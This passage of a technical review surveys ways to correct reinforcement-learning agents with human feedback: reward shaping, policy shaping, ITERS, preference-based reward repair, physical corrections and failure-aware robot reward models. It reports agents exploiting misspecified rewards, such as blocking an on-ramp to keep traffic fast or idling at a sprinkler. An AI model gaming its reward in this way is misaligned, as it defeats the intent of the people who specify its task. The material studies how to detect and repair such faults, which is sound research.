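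Raising the potential everywhere else works better. Suppose it is 20 in every state except at the glass and at the goal, where it is 0. Once the robot has stepped aside at random a few times, stepping aside looks worth about 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for pressing. Each move it then tries turns out to be worth less than 20, so it switches to untried moves, which can take it through the doorway. If the goal reward is 20, it keeps using the doorway, but if the reward is 15, it returns to the glass once its estimates have settled.

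Wiewiora uses the equivalence to warn that an agent whose action values start too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal even once. If the values start high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how sensitive learning is to these starting values. On a 25 × 25 grid, they set each state's potential to its true value under the best policy, which is the best guidance a potential can give. Agents whose action values started at 0 learned quickly, and those that started at 0.01 did even better. Agents that started at −1 or 1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

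After its first try, an action looks better than the untried ones only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. If this threshold is too high, the agent ranks good actions below untried ones, and if it is too low, the agent ranks bad actions above them. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to all the potentials, which shifts the reward on every ordinary step by a fixed amount b. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every step earns −1. A shift of 1 cancels that, and agents with this shift learned the best policies. Of the other shifts they tried, only 0 produced agents that solved the task reliably.

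The constant can cause problems where a run ends, because the potential there must be 0 for the guarantee to hold. In one grid experiment, the correction made every ending look very attractive, including the arbitrary point where the program cut off a long run, so some agents kept returning to where an earlier run had stopped. People who give feedback know nothing about starting values, so the engineer has to make this adjustment.

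### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

A potential describes states, so it cannot directly express a person's objection to an action. Even if an engineer assigns potentials to state-action pairs, the advice can cancel out. In an example from Harutyunyan and colleagues, an expert tries to encourage the same action in two states by giving both pairs a potential of 1. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0.

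One solution is to let the agent learn the potential. Alongside its ordinary action values, the agent learns a second set, Φ(s, a), from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses the changing values of Φ to calculate the shaping reward. Suppose the advice is −p for pressing. Then Φ for pressing settles at p + 0.9p + 0.81p + … = 10p, and the shaping reward for each press is 0.9 × 10p − 10p = −p, which is exactly the penalty the person intended. Direct rewards for moving right or down had trapped the agent in a loop on the 20 × 20 grid, but the same advice in this form made learning much faster.

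Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the best policy stays the same so long as Φ starts at 0. The glass wall is a counterexample. If each press really earns 1 − p, then pressing is worth 10(1 − p), and a penalty above 0.114 changes the best policy when the goal reward is 15. A method therefore cannot reproduce every penalty faithfully and also preserve the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof, which used the starting value of Φ. To recover the original action values, the agent must add the current value of Φ when it chooses an action. At the glass, this adds back 10p and returns the value of pressing to 10. They confirmed the problem on a 2 × 2 grid with an "expert" that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never reached the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did.

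However, when given good advice, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent given no advice. When the advice is praise, Φ keeps falling as the agent learns. The agent then adds a more negative number than the one used in its earlier shaping rewards, which discourages the actions that the expert praised.

Their replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary action values Q from the original reward and keeps the advice in Φ. It chooses the action with the highest value of

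Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of runs. While ξ is above 0, pressing scores 10 − ξ × 10p, so a greedy robot leaves the glass if p exceeds 1/ξ. This threshold is 1 at the start and 2 when ξ has halved. If the robot finds the doorway in time, it keeps using the doorway when the goal reward is 20, but goes back to pressing once ξ reaches 0 if the reward is 15.

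In tests on the same small grid, this method recovered from bad advice. On the larger grid and a pole-balancing task, it learned faster with good advice than an agent without advice. But Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast the weight should fall based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight lasted 5 runs for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. An engineer working with a real person would not know in advance which setting to use, and all the advice in these tests came from programs.

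### Changing the choice instead of the reward

Policy invariant explicit shaping belongs to an older family of methods that use feedback when the agent chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compared four ways to combine an ordinary learning agent with H(s, a), TAMER's model of the trainer's judgement. The weight β sets how much the model counts.

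| Method | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | Adds βH(s, a) to the reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH(s, a) to the action value, both when learning and when choosing |
| Action biasing | Adds βH(s, a) to the action value only when choosing |
| Control sharing | With probability β, takes the action that H rates highest, and otherwise chooses as usual |

The researchers tested the methods on Mountain Car, with models from two trainers, and on a pole-balancing task, with a model that one of the researchers had trained. To count as a full success, a method had to beat both the learning agent alone and the trainer's model alone, in both total reward over the run and final performance.

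Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation succeeded fully only on pole balancing, where it still earned significantly less reward than those two methods. Reward shaping helped on Mountain Car but made no significant difference on pole balancing, even at the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing were also less affected by a badly chosen weight. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback should guide the agent's actions and leave the agent to learn accurate values from its own experience.

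At the glass, action biasing has a drawback that their tasks did not expose. Suppose H is −1 for pressing and 0 for everything else. Pressing keeps its value of 10, so action biasing changes a greedy robot's choice only if β exceeds 10. If it does, the change is immediate and doesn't take 69 complaints. But after the robot steps aside, its estimate for going back is still 9, so it goes back unless the person objects to that move too. A penalty in the reward would eventually lower this estimate, because Q-learning passes values backward from state to state. Action biasing therefore suits trainers who judge steps all along the route, as TAMER's trainers do.

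Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from its ordinary reward, which is closer to what happens when someone notices a robot stuck at a wall. The weight given to the trainer's feedback rose in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given it, and faded elsewhere. One of the researchers trained agents either from the start or after they had practised alone for 20 or 25 runs. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than the agent without feedback. The smallest gain, from control sharing on pole balancing, nearly doubled the reward, but each condition had only three training sessions, too few for statistical tests.

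### Policy shaping: feedback as evidence about the best action

Every method so far needs someone to decide how many points a "bad" is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoid this decision by treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action is the best one. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

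Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the raised mark stands for the exponent Δ.

With C = 0.8, a single "wrong" gives the action a probability of 0.2, and three give it about 0.015. The agent multiplies this by the probability its ordinary learning assigns to the action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Advise also assumes that only one action per state is best.

Without that extra assumption, and before anyone objects, a robot with ε = 0.1 and four moves to choose from presses with probability 0.925.

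| "Wrong" labels for pressing | Probability of pressing, C = 0.8 | Probability of pressing, C = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Five objections from a fairly reliable person nearly stop the robot from pressing, whatever the size of the rewards, while five from someone barely better than chance have little effect. As with action biasing, though, the labels affect only the state and action they concern, so the robot may still return to the glass from nearby.

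The multiplication assumes that the person and the reward both give information about the same best action. This is true when the goal reward is 20. When it is 15, the reward favours pressing while the person favours the detour, and more experience makes the agent's own learning more confident in the wrong action. Policy shaping cannot detect that the reward is at fault.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated human. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible. The "moderate" simulated human responded half the time and was right 80% of the time.

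| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise did best with perfect feedback, but action biasing and reward shaping beat it on Pac-Man with moderate feedback. The researchers had set C to its true value for Advise, while they had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings.

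The comparison also shows that the size of a feedback reward is hard to choose, because the right size depends on both the task's own rewards and how reliable the person is. When the researchers made each label worth more than 1 point in Frogger, agents with reward shaping could get stuck in endless loops, even though reaching the goal was worth 500 points. In Pac-Man, 100 points per label worked best with perfect feedback, and the agent only moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away. For action biasing in Pac-Man, 1,000 points per label helped when feedback was moderately reliable but did serious harm when it was right only 55% of the time.

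In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues later tested the approach with 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and marked actions as correct or bad. The researchers then trained agents with these labels, setting C to 0.7. On one board, agents averaged 462 points over 1,000 games with people's labels, 444 with labels from a simulated human, and 426 with none. On a harder board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354, in the same order.

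The people did better than the simulated human because they accepted any sensible way to win. The simulated human used one winning policy and marked every departure from it as bad, even when the alternative would also have won. Experiments with simulated humans can therefore underestimate what real feedback achieves. The reward here was also sound, and agents without feedback eventually learned to play both boards perfectly, so the labels only had to speed up learning.

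## Correcting a misspecified reward from behaviour that people reject

When the goal reward is 15, pressing against the glass is the best policy, so more training will not stop the robot from doing it, and the reward has to change. An engineer who knew about the fault could subtract 0.2 for every press. Usually, nobody knows until they watch the robot at the glass, and they then have only a recording of bad behaviour. A learning program has to work out from the recording which steps to penalise. The agent then has to train again, and someone has to watch it again, because the new best policy may be wrong in a different way.

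### Marking the bad part of a run

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, turned this loop into a method called ITERS. Despite its title, the method does not use potential-based shaping, which could not repair the reward. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent trains on the current reward for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task.
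2. The program shows the person the ten runs that earned the most under that reward.
3. The person marks where a bad stretch begins and ends. A stretch can be up to five or seven steps long.
4. The person can explain the mark by pointing to a feature of the state, to the actions, or to a simple rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
5. The program generates 10,000 similar stretches. It keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest.
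6. A neural network R_s learns from these examples to predict how many times the person has marked a given kind of stretch.

In the next round, the agent trains on

r = R_env − λR_s

Here R_env is the original reward, and λ sets how much each mark counts. The network takes the agent's last few steps as input. The paper prints a plus sign in front of λR_s, but it should be a minus sign, because the paper's text calls the term a penalty. R_s is a count of complaints and never negative, so adding it would reward the agent for behaviour that people reject.

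Showing the highest-scoring runs is a good way to find exploits, because an agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it. All ten runs would probably show the robot pressing against the glass.

Counting the marks also lets the penalty grow if λ is set too low. With λ = 0.1, one mark subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each press, slightly less than the 0.114 needed to make the detour the better policy. If the robot keeps pressing, the person marks it again and the penalty rises to 0.2, which is enough.

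A careless explanation can teach the network the wrong penalty. If the person names contact with the glass, all 10,000 generated stretches involve that contact. But if they name the action of moving forward, the stretches show the robot moving forward all over the room, and the network learns to penalise a move that the robot needs to get through the doorway.

### Three tests with a simulated human

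Gajcin and colleagues tried ITERS on three tasks, each with something missing from its reward. A simulated human supplied every mark and explanation.

| Task | Missing from the reward | What the simulated human marked | Explanation | Best λ | Average number of marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | The actions | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway driving | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | The car's sideways position | 2 | 123.33 |
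| Stock ordering | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | A rule | 0.5 | 4.34 |

In the grid world, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning on the spot. From six squares away, walking to the goal totals −5 and turning forever totals 0, so the agent turned forever. One mark at λ = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each step spent turning. Without discounting, walking is then better only if the agent would otherwise turn for more than 50 steps. With three marks, the threshold is about 17 steps.

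With an average of three marks over 50 rounds, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. It learned more slowly at λ = 0.2 than at 0.1, and the researchers suspect that the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions.

Driving needed many more marks because a car can weave between lanes in many ways. The agent ended up changing lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward. The researchers plotted lane changes because the total reward hardly differed between the agents, so this test gives little evidence of whether the car drove better in other respects. In stock ordering, the agent matched the true-reward agent within 30 rounds, although it could see only its current stock, not how many orders it had already placed that week.

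Two of these tasks needed very few marks, but the simulated human always named the right cause. Real people may be vague or mistaken about what bothers them, and a manager who can state the rule "no more than five orders a week" has already nearly written the missing part of the reward. The researchers also chose the best λ by trying several values and comparing the results with an agent trained on the true reward, which a real user would not have. They left a user study for later work.

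### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A person who can't explain what is wrong may still be able to say which of two runs is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use only such preferences in their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from the reward the designers wrote, called the *proxy*, and learns a correction g for each step:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

At the glass, g has to change the reward for only one action, pressing. That should be easier than learning a whole reward function.

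In each round, the agent trains on the repaired reward. The program then collects several runs from the agent and the same number from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a policy copied from a few demonstrations. The person compares every agent run with every reference run, and the program refits g to all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy provides contrast, since an agent that relies on one exploit produces similar runs. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent should water tomatoes on a grid, but a sprinkler square makes them all look watered. A rival method compared the agent's runs only with each other. Its agent passed three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the better runs visited more of these three. The method raised the reward for that corner of the grid, and the agent never explored the rest.

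To learn from a comparison, the program needs a model of how people choose. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger difference between the returns R₁ and R₂ makes the choice more predictable:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

With a goal reward of 15, the proxy gives the detour 8.86 and pressing 10, so it predicts that people will prefer the detour only 24% of the time. Raising this to 90% requires changing the difference from −1.14 to about 2.2, a shift of 3.34. The program could add 3.34 to the detour, subtract 3.34 from pressing, or split the change between them, and all of these fit the comparison equally well.

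The method chooses between them with a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- **L_pref** is small when the repaired reward predicts the person's choices well.
- **L⁺** applies to pairs that the proxy already ranks as the person does. It averages the squared total correction for both runs, which keeps g near zero on both.
- **L⁻** applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. It averages the squared total correction for the preferred run only.

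The proxy ranks the glass pair wrongly, so L⁻ applies. Raising the detour's reward by x adds x² to L⁻, while lowering the reward for pressing adds nothing. The repair that adds least to L⁻ therefore lowers the reward for pressing by the full 3.34. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the program collects more pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so later comparisons can still raise a reward that was too low.

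### Why lowering works better than raising

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the loss for proxy rewards that are too high, which they say covers most known examples of reward hacking. Another reason to lower the reward for the rejected run is that the preferred run is often mediocre, and raising the reward for everything the reference policy does teaches the agent to copy that policy.

In the tomato grid, for example, the reference policy visited only three of the tomatoes. When the researchers removed L⁺ and L⁻, the agent learned to visit those three and did not explore further. With the full loss, the sprinkler's value fell while places the agent had not tried kept the value the proxy had given them, so the agent moved on to the next most promising place.

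The paper also gives an idealised example, illustrated here with 100 options. The proxy ranks a bad option first and the best option second, and the reference policy picks a mediocre one. A single comparison pushes the bad option below the mediocre one, so the agent switches to the best. If the program compared options at random, it would need 50 comparisons on average to reach one involving the bad option.

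But the repair can also stop too early if the proxy's second-ranked behaviour is only somewhat better than what the reference policy does. The person prefers that behaviour and the proxy already ranks it higher, so L⁺ discourages any further change. The agent then never tries a better option to which the proxy assigns too little reward.

In their main theorem, the researchers prove that *regret*, the compared policies' total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that a run's true return is a weighted sum of features known in advance. It also requires the algorithm to drop the reference policy at times and instead compare the two policies, among those that might still be best, whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those two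 policies is infeasible in large tasks. The main experiments left this step out, so the theorem does not cover them.

A different theorem applies to the simpler algorithm. It guarantees that once the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem requires, among other things, error-free judgements. The experiments used noisy ones, so this guarantee does not strictly cover them either.

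### How well the repair worked

The experiments used four tasks in which agents are known to exploit the written reward. A simulated human again gave all the feedback, choosing between runs according to the true reward, with some random error.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
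| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Highway merging | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Blocked the on-ramp so that highway traffic stayed fast | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |

At ten seconds per comparison, a real person would need about 17 hours to judge the 6,241 pairs in one round of the lockdown task. But the pairs come from only 79 runs of each of the two policies, so someone who could rank the 158 runs once would avoid most of that work.

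Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with five alternatives. One trained the agent on the proxy reward but discouraged it from straying far from the reference policy. Two learned an entirely new reward from comparisons, one with that restriction and one without. The other two learned a correction to the proxy using only the standard loss, L_pref, again with and without the restriction.

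After two rounds, reward repair was well ahead of all five alternatives in every task except highway merging, where it tied with learning a new reward. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its agents did better than the reference policy. With nine runs per method, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some point in every task except highway merging.

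Learning a new reward went wrong on the tomato grid. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better run visited more tomatoes, so the program learned to reward every step onto a tomato square. The agent then stayed at a single tomato. Marklund and colleagues described this confusion of means and ends.

The method worked nearly as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the original ones. It also repaired proxies that were too harsh, although the tomato task then took more comparisons. But when the researchers replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance, so it needs a proxy that contains some information about the task.

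Performance on the tomato grid held up when the judgements were slightly noisier, but fell when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct judgement to 75%. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent perform worse, so a repair can leave or create faults that appear only with more training.

### Pushing the robot into a better path

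Both methods so far use human feedback only after a run is over. A person can object to a robot arm's behaviour during the run by pushing the arm. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong.

Their robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as path length and height above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights θ by the difference in features:

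θ ← θ + α[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α is the learning rate. The robot replans its path with the updated weights and carries on.

Suppose someone pushes the robot away from the glass. The original path has eight steps of contact with the glass and the corrected one has two, so with α = 0.1 the weight on contact falls by 0.6. If the corrected path is also three steps longer, the weight on path length rises by 0.3. The robot learns to avoid the glass, but also learns an unintended preference for longer routes.

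Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the robot would learn about contact and ignore path length. This works if people correct one feature at a time and the push changes that feature more than any other.

People tested both ideas on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup. In the first study, ten participants corrected a robot that tilted the cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop. They needed less force and less time with a robot that learned from their pushes than with one that treated pushes as disturbances, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it more predictable.

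The second study, with 12 people, compared updating one weight at a time with updating all of them at once. When both the cup's angle and height were wrong, updating one weight at a time made the final weights more accurate. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle from accidental changes but learned the height less well. In both cases it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, but it did not reduce the time or force people used.

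These participants knew exactly what to teach because the researchers had shown them the desired path. All but one of the 22 participants across the two studies had a technical background. The robot also knew the two or three relevant features from the start. If it had no feature for contact with the glass, no number of pushes could teach it to avoid that contact.

### Changing the scene instead of the path

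Even when the robot has the right features, one push may not show which one matters. Pushing the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop. Someone who wants the robot to keep cups away from laptops cannot show this by moving the arm, because the distance between the two objects stays the same.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person change the scene instead. The robot's motion replays unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion is the same, only the moved object can explain the improvement. At the glass wall, a person could replay the robot's straight path and slide the glass aside. The path would then be acceptable, which would show that the problem was the glass, not the robot's direction or speed.

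The program learns a new feature from each edit, whose value should fall steadily as the scene goes from unacceptable to acceptable. Ngui and colleagues tried several models for this. Their *relational* model describes each object by hand-chosen quantities, such as its type and distance from the robot's hand. Their *graph* models instead learn the relations between objects.

When a cup stood beside a laptop and only the laptop mattered, corrections to the robot's path did not let any model single out the laptop. With scene edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned roughly the right area to avoid. The graph models marked too wide an area, which could make a robot take needless detours.

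The graph models did better on a conditional preference to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They learned from paths with an open cup and paths with a closed cup labelled "no preference", and made almost no error for the closed cup. This feedback consisted of corrections to the robot's path, so the success came from giving the model information about the cup and did not require scene edits.

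Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves and plan a user study. It is not yet clear whether people who lack their knowledge would also move only the object that bothers them when editing a scene.

### Teaching reward models what failure looks like

Nobody can write a separate reward for every household task, so robotics researchers increasingly use a general *reward model*, a neural network that takes a video of a robot and a written instruction and scores how well the robot is doing. Such a model can also be misspecified, usually because it was trained mostly on successes.

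*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people who had watched robots carry out tasks and scored each run from 0 to 100. The models ranked pairs of runs the same way people did 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. Like the reward for pressing against the glass, these scores followed signs of progress.

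The researchers then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, based on GPT-5, without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made little difference, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, the model also needed step-by-step scores showing where the reward should have dropped, which improved accuracy by about 10%. People had judged only whole runs, so the model generated ten sets of step-by-step scores for each pair of runs, and the researchers kept one whose totals agreed with the human preference.

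One objection is that the models lack information about force and touch, which more failure videos can't supply. Tian and colleagues reply that the human judges also lacked this information and still noticed the failures. Another objection is that nobody can safely collect every kind of failure, but the researchers mainly want laboratories to keep the data from failures that already happen.

Large collections of failures are now available for training. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million runs, many of them failed or clumsy. A failed run's progress at each moment is hard to measure, so they used comparisons between runs instead. When a pair contained an expert demonstration and a failure at the same task, the program labelled the demonstration as better without a person having to judge.

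They measured what each ingredient added by training versions of the model without it. The table shows how well each version ordered failed and successful runs, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The real scenes also included partly successful runs.

| Training | Simulated tasks | Unfamiliar real scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress scores from successful runs | 0.63 | 0.31 |
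| The same, plus comparisons without failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the simulated tasks, adding the failures increased the number of training runs from 1,709 to 3,638, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Agents trained with the final version also learned two new simulated tasks faster than those trained with the other versions. On a real arm, reinforcement learning with the full model raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With a competing reward model, success reached 55%, partly because that model often gave its highest score for picking up the wrong object.

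Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, tested explicit penalties for failure. They collected 124,354 simulated robot runs, of which 85,969 failed, and labelled a subset with what had gone wrong, such as a slipped grasp. Their reward model predicts these failures as well as progress and success, and the agent receives

reward = gain in progress + success at the end − penalties for predicted failures

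Progress counts as a gain or a loss, so the robot earns nothing by dropping an object and picking it up again.

The robots trained on five simulated tasks. Their average success rate was 38.0% before this training, 40.8% after training with the simulator's own success signal, and 40.0% with a learned reward for progress and success alone. It rose to 50.6% when the learned reward also included the penalties. Both learned reward models had trained on the same runs, including failures, and the one without penalties was slightly better at predicting progress. The improvement therefore seems to come from identifying the failures and penalising the robot for them.

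Google's Gemini model drafted the failure labels, and people checked and corrected some of them. In a sample, Gemini's labels agreed with the human reference 82.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Some penalties will therefore have been for behaviour that a person would have accepted.

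## Redirecting exploration when the reward is right but the agent is stuck

With a goal reward of 20, the detour is already the best policy, so the reward doesn't need repair. The robot only has to go through the doorway often enough to learn the value of that route. Feedback that gets it to do so can be temporary and even partly wrong, because the reward still determines which behaviour the robot keeps.

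### Why distance to the goal misleads

Designers often reward an agent for ending a run at a short straight-line distance from its goal, which fails when something blocks the direct way. Suppose the room is a grid and the goal is two squares ahead of the robot, with the glass in between. The route goes two squares right, two forward through the doorway and two left. The number of moves left falls with each move along this route, but the straight-line distance rises from 2 to 2.24 and then 2.83, and doesn't fall below 2 until the fifth move.

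Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, built a map with a trap of this kind. The trap was at most 10 moves from the start, and the goal was more than 80 moves away. An agent with a reward for being close to the goal fell into the trap and was still there when training ended. Another agent, which earned reward only at the goal, kept exploring and never got closer than the trap. Jiang and Qin's own agent learned to estimate D, the number of moves from a state s to the goal g:

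D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g), with D(g, g) = 0

This agent also fell into the trap at first, but later left it and found the goal, probably because of how the formula updates the estimate D. Pressing against the glass leaves the robot where it is, so each press raises D there by one, until the squares to the side look closer to the goal. A reward of −1 for every step, without discounting, has the same effect.

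On a larger map with up to nine obstacles, the same method succeeded in about half of the tests, and in about 80% when the program also searched for *bridge points*. A bridge point is an intermediate state that makes the estimated route through it shorter than the current estimate from start to goal. The doorway at the glass wall is a bridge point, and a robot that heads there first never has to move away from its current target. A person could point out the doorway at once, but in these experiments a program searched for the bridge points.

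### Rewarding distance from the trap

Trott and colleagues keep the straight-line distance but add an *anti-goal* ḡ, a place the agent should stay away from. The reward depends on the state s in which a run ends:

r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and otherwise min[0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)]

Here d is the distance between two places, and δ is how close the agent must get for the run to count as a success. In the table, the anti-goal is the robot's position at the glass.

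| Where the run ends | Moves left | Reward for distance alone | Reward with the anti-goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the glass | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| One square to the side | 5 | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| Two squares to the side | 4 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| In the doorway | 3 | −2.24 | 0 |
| Just past the doorway | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| One square from the goal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| At the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the anti-goal, every step toward the doorway raises the reward. Only the goal scores above 0, so the extra term can't make anywhere else the best place to end up.

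A fixed anti-goal can still create a new trap. If the robot walks ten squares along the glass in the wrong direction, it scores −0.20, and turning back lowers the score. Trott and colleagues therefore chose the anti-goal by hand only in a first small test. For harder tasks they developed Sibling Rivalry, which finds anti-goals from pairs of runs:

1. The agent follows the same policy twice, with the same start and the same goal.
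2. The place where each run ends becomes the other run's anti-goal.
3. The agent always learns from the run that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer run only if that run reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of the other.

While the agent is stuck, the closer run usually ends in the trap, so its endpoint becomes the anti-goal, the place to avoid. If the agent later gets stuck somewhere else, the anti-goal moves there.

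In a 10 × 10 maze, agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to reach the goal in all five training runs, while agents trained with the plain distance reward never did. *Hindsight relabelling*, which treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal, worked in one training run of five. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach the goal in every training run with Sibling Rivalry, but in only two of five with a bonus for surprising experiences.

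A distance reward can trap an agent even when nothing blocks its path to the goal. In another task, the agent moved over a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Early in training it switched pixels almost at random, which usually made the copy worse, so agents with the distance reward learned to stop switching. In a Minecraft building task, agents with that reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 runs. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned both tasks.

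How well the method works depends on ε. In the 10 × 10 maze, low values made the agent explore with little progress, and high values sent it back to the corridor where agents with the plain distance reward got stuck. In the longest U-shaped mazes, only a narrow range of values worked well.

Trott and colleagues did not test human feedback, but a person could supply the anti-goal ḡ by pressing "bad" while the robot leans on the glass. This would mark the same place that Sibling Rivalry finds by comparing runs. An ordinary penalty has to exceed 1 before a greedy robot leaves the glass, and it gives no direction afterwards, whereas the anti-goal would reward each further step away. The person would have to press "bad" again at every new trap.

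### Letting people choose where to explore

People can also point out promising places. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, show a person two states that the agent has reached and ask which is closer to the goal. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), fits a model f of the distance to the goal to these answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It then uses f only to pick the state from which the agent explores next:

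P(s) = e^(−αf(s)) / (the sum of e^(−αf(s′)) over all states s′ reached so far)

A higher α gives people's answers more weight. The agent travels to the chosen state with its current policy and acts at random from there. Afterwards, the policy learns from the recorded runs by hindsight relabelling, which doesn't use the answers. A run that ended in the doorway is a correct example of how to get to the doorway, even if the agent was meant to go elsewhere.

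Suppose people wrongly judge the glass to be closer than the doorway, so that f is 1 at the glass and 3 in the doorway. An agent rewarded with −f would settle at the glass. If those were the only two states, HuGE would still explore from the doorway 12% of the time at α = 1, and 27% at α = 0.5. Mistaken answers therefore slow the search but don't change what counts as reaching the goal. When Torne and colleagues added noise to simulated answers in a four-room maze, the agent needed more steps but still learned the task.

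The experiment compared HuGE with a standard method that learns a reward from preferences and trains the agent on it. Simulated humans answered the questions for both methods. The numbers are the agents' average final distances from the goal over four training runs, in units that differ by task.

| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from preferences | Hindsight relabelling alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
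| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen, three steps in order | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

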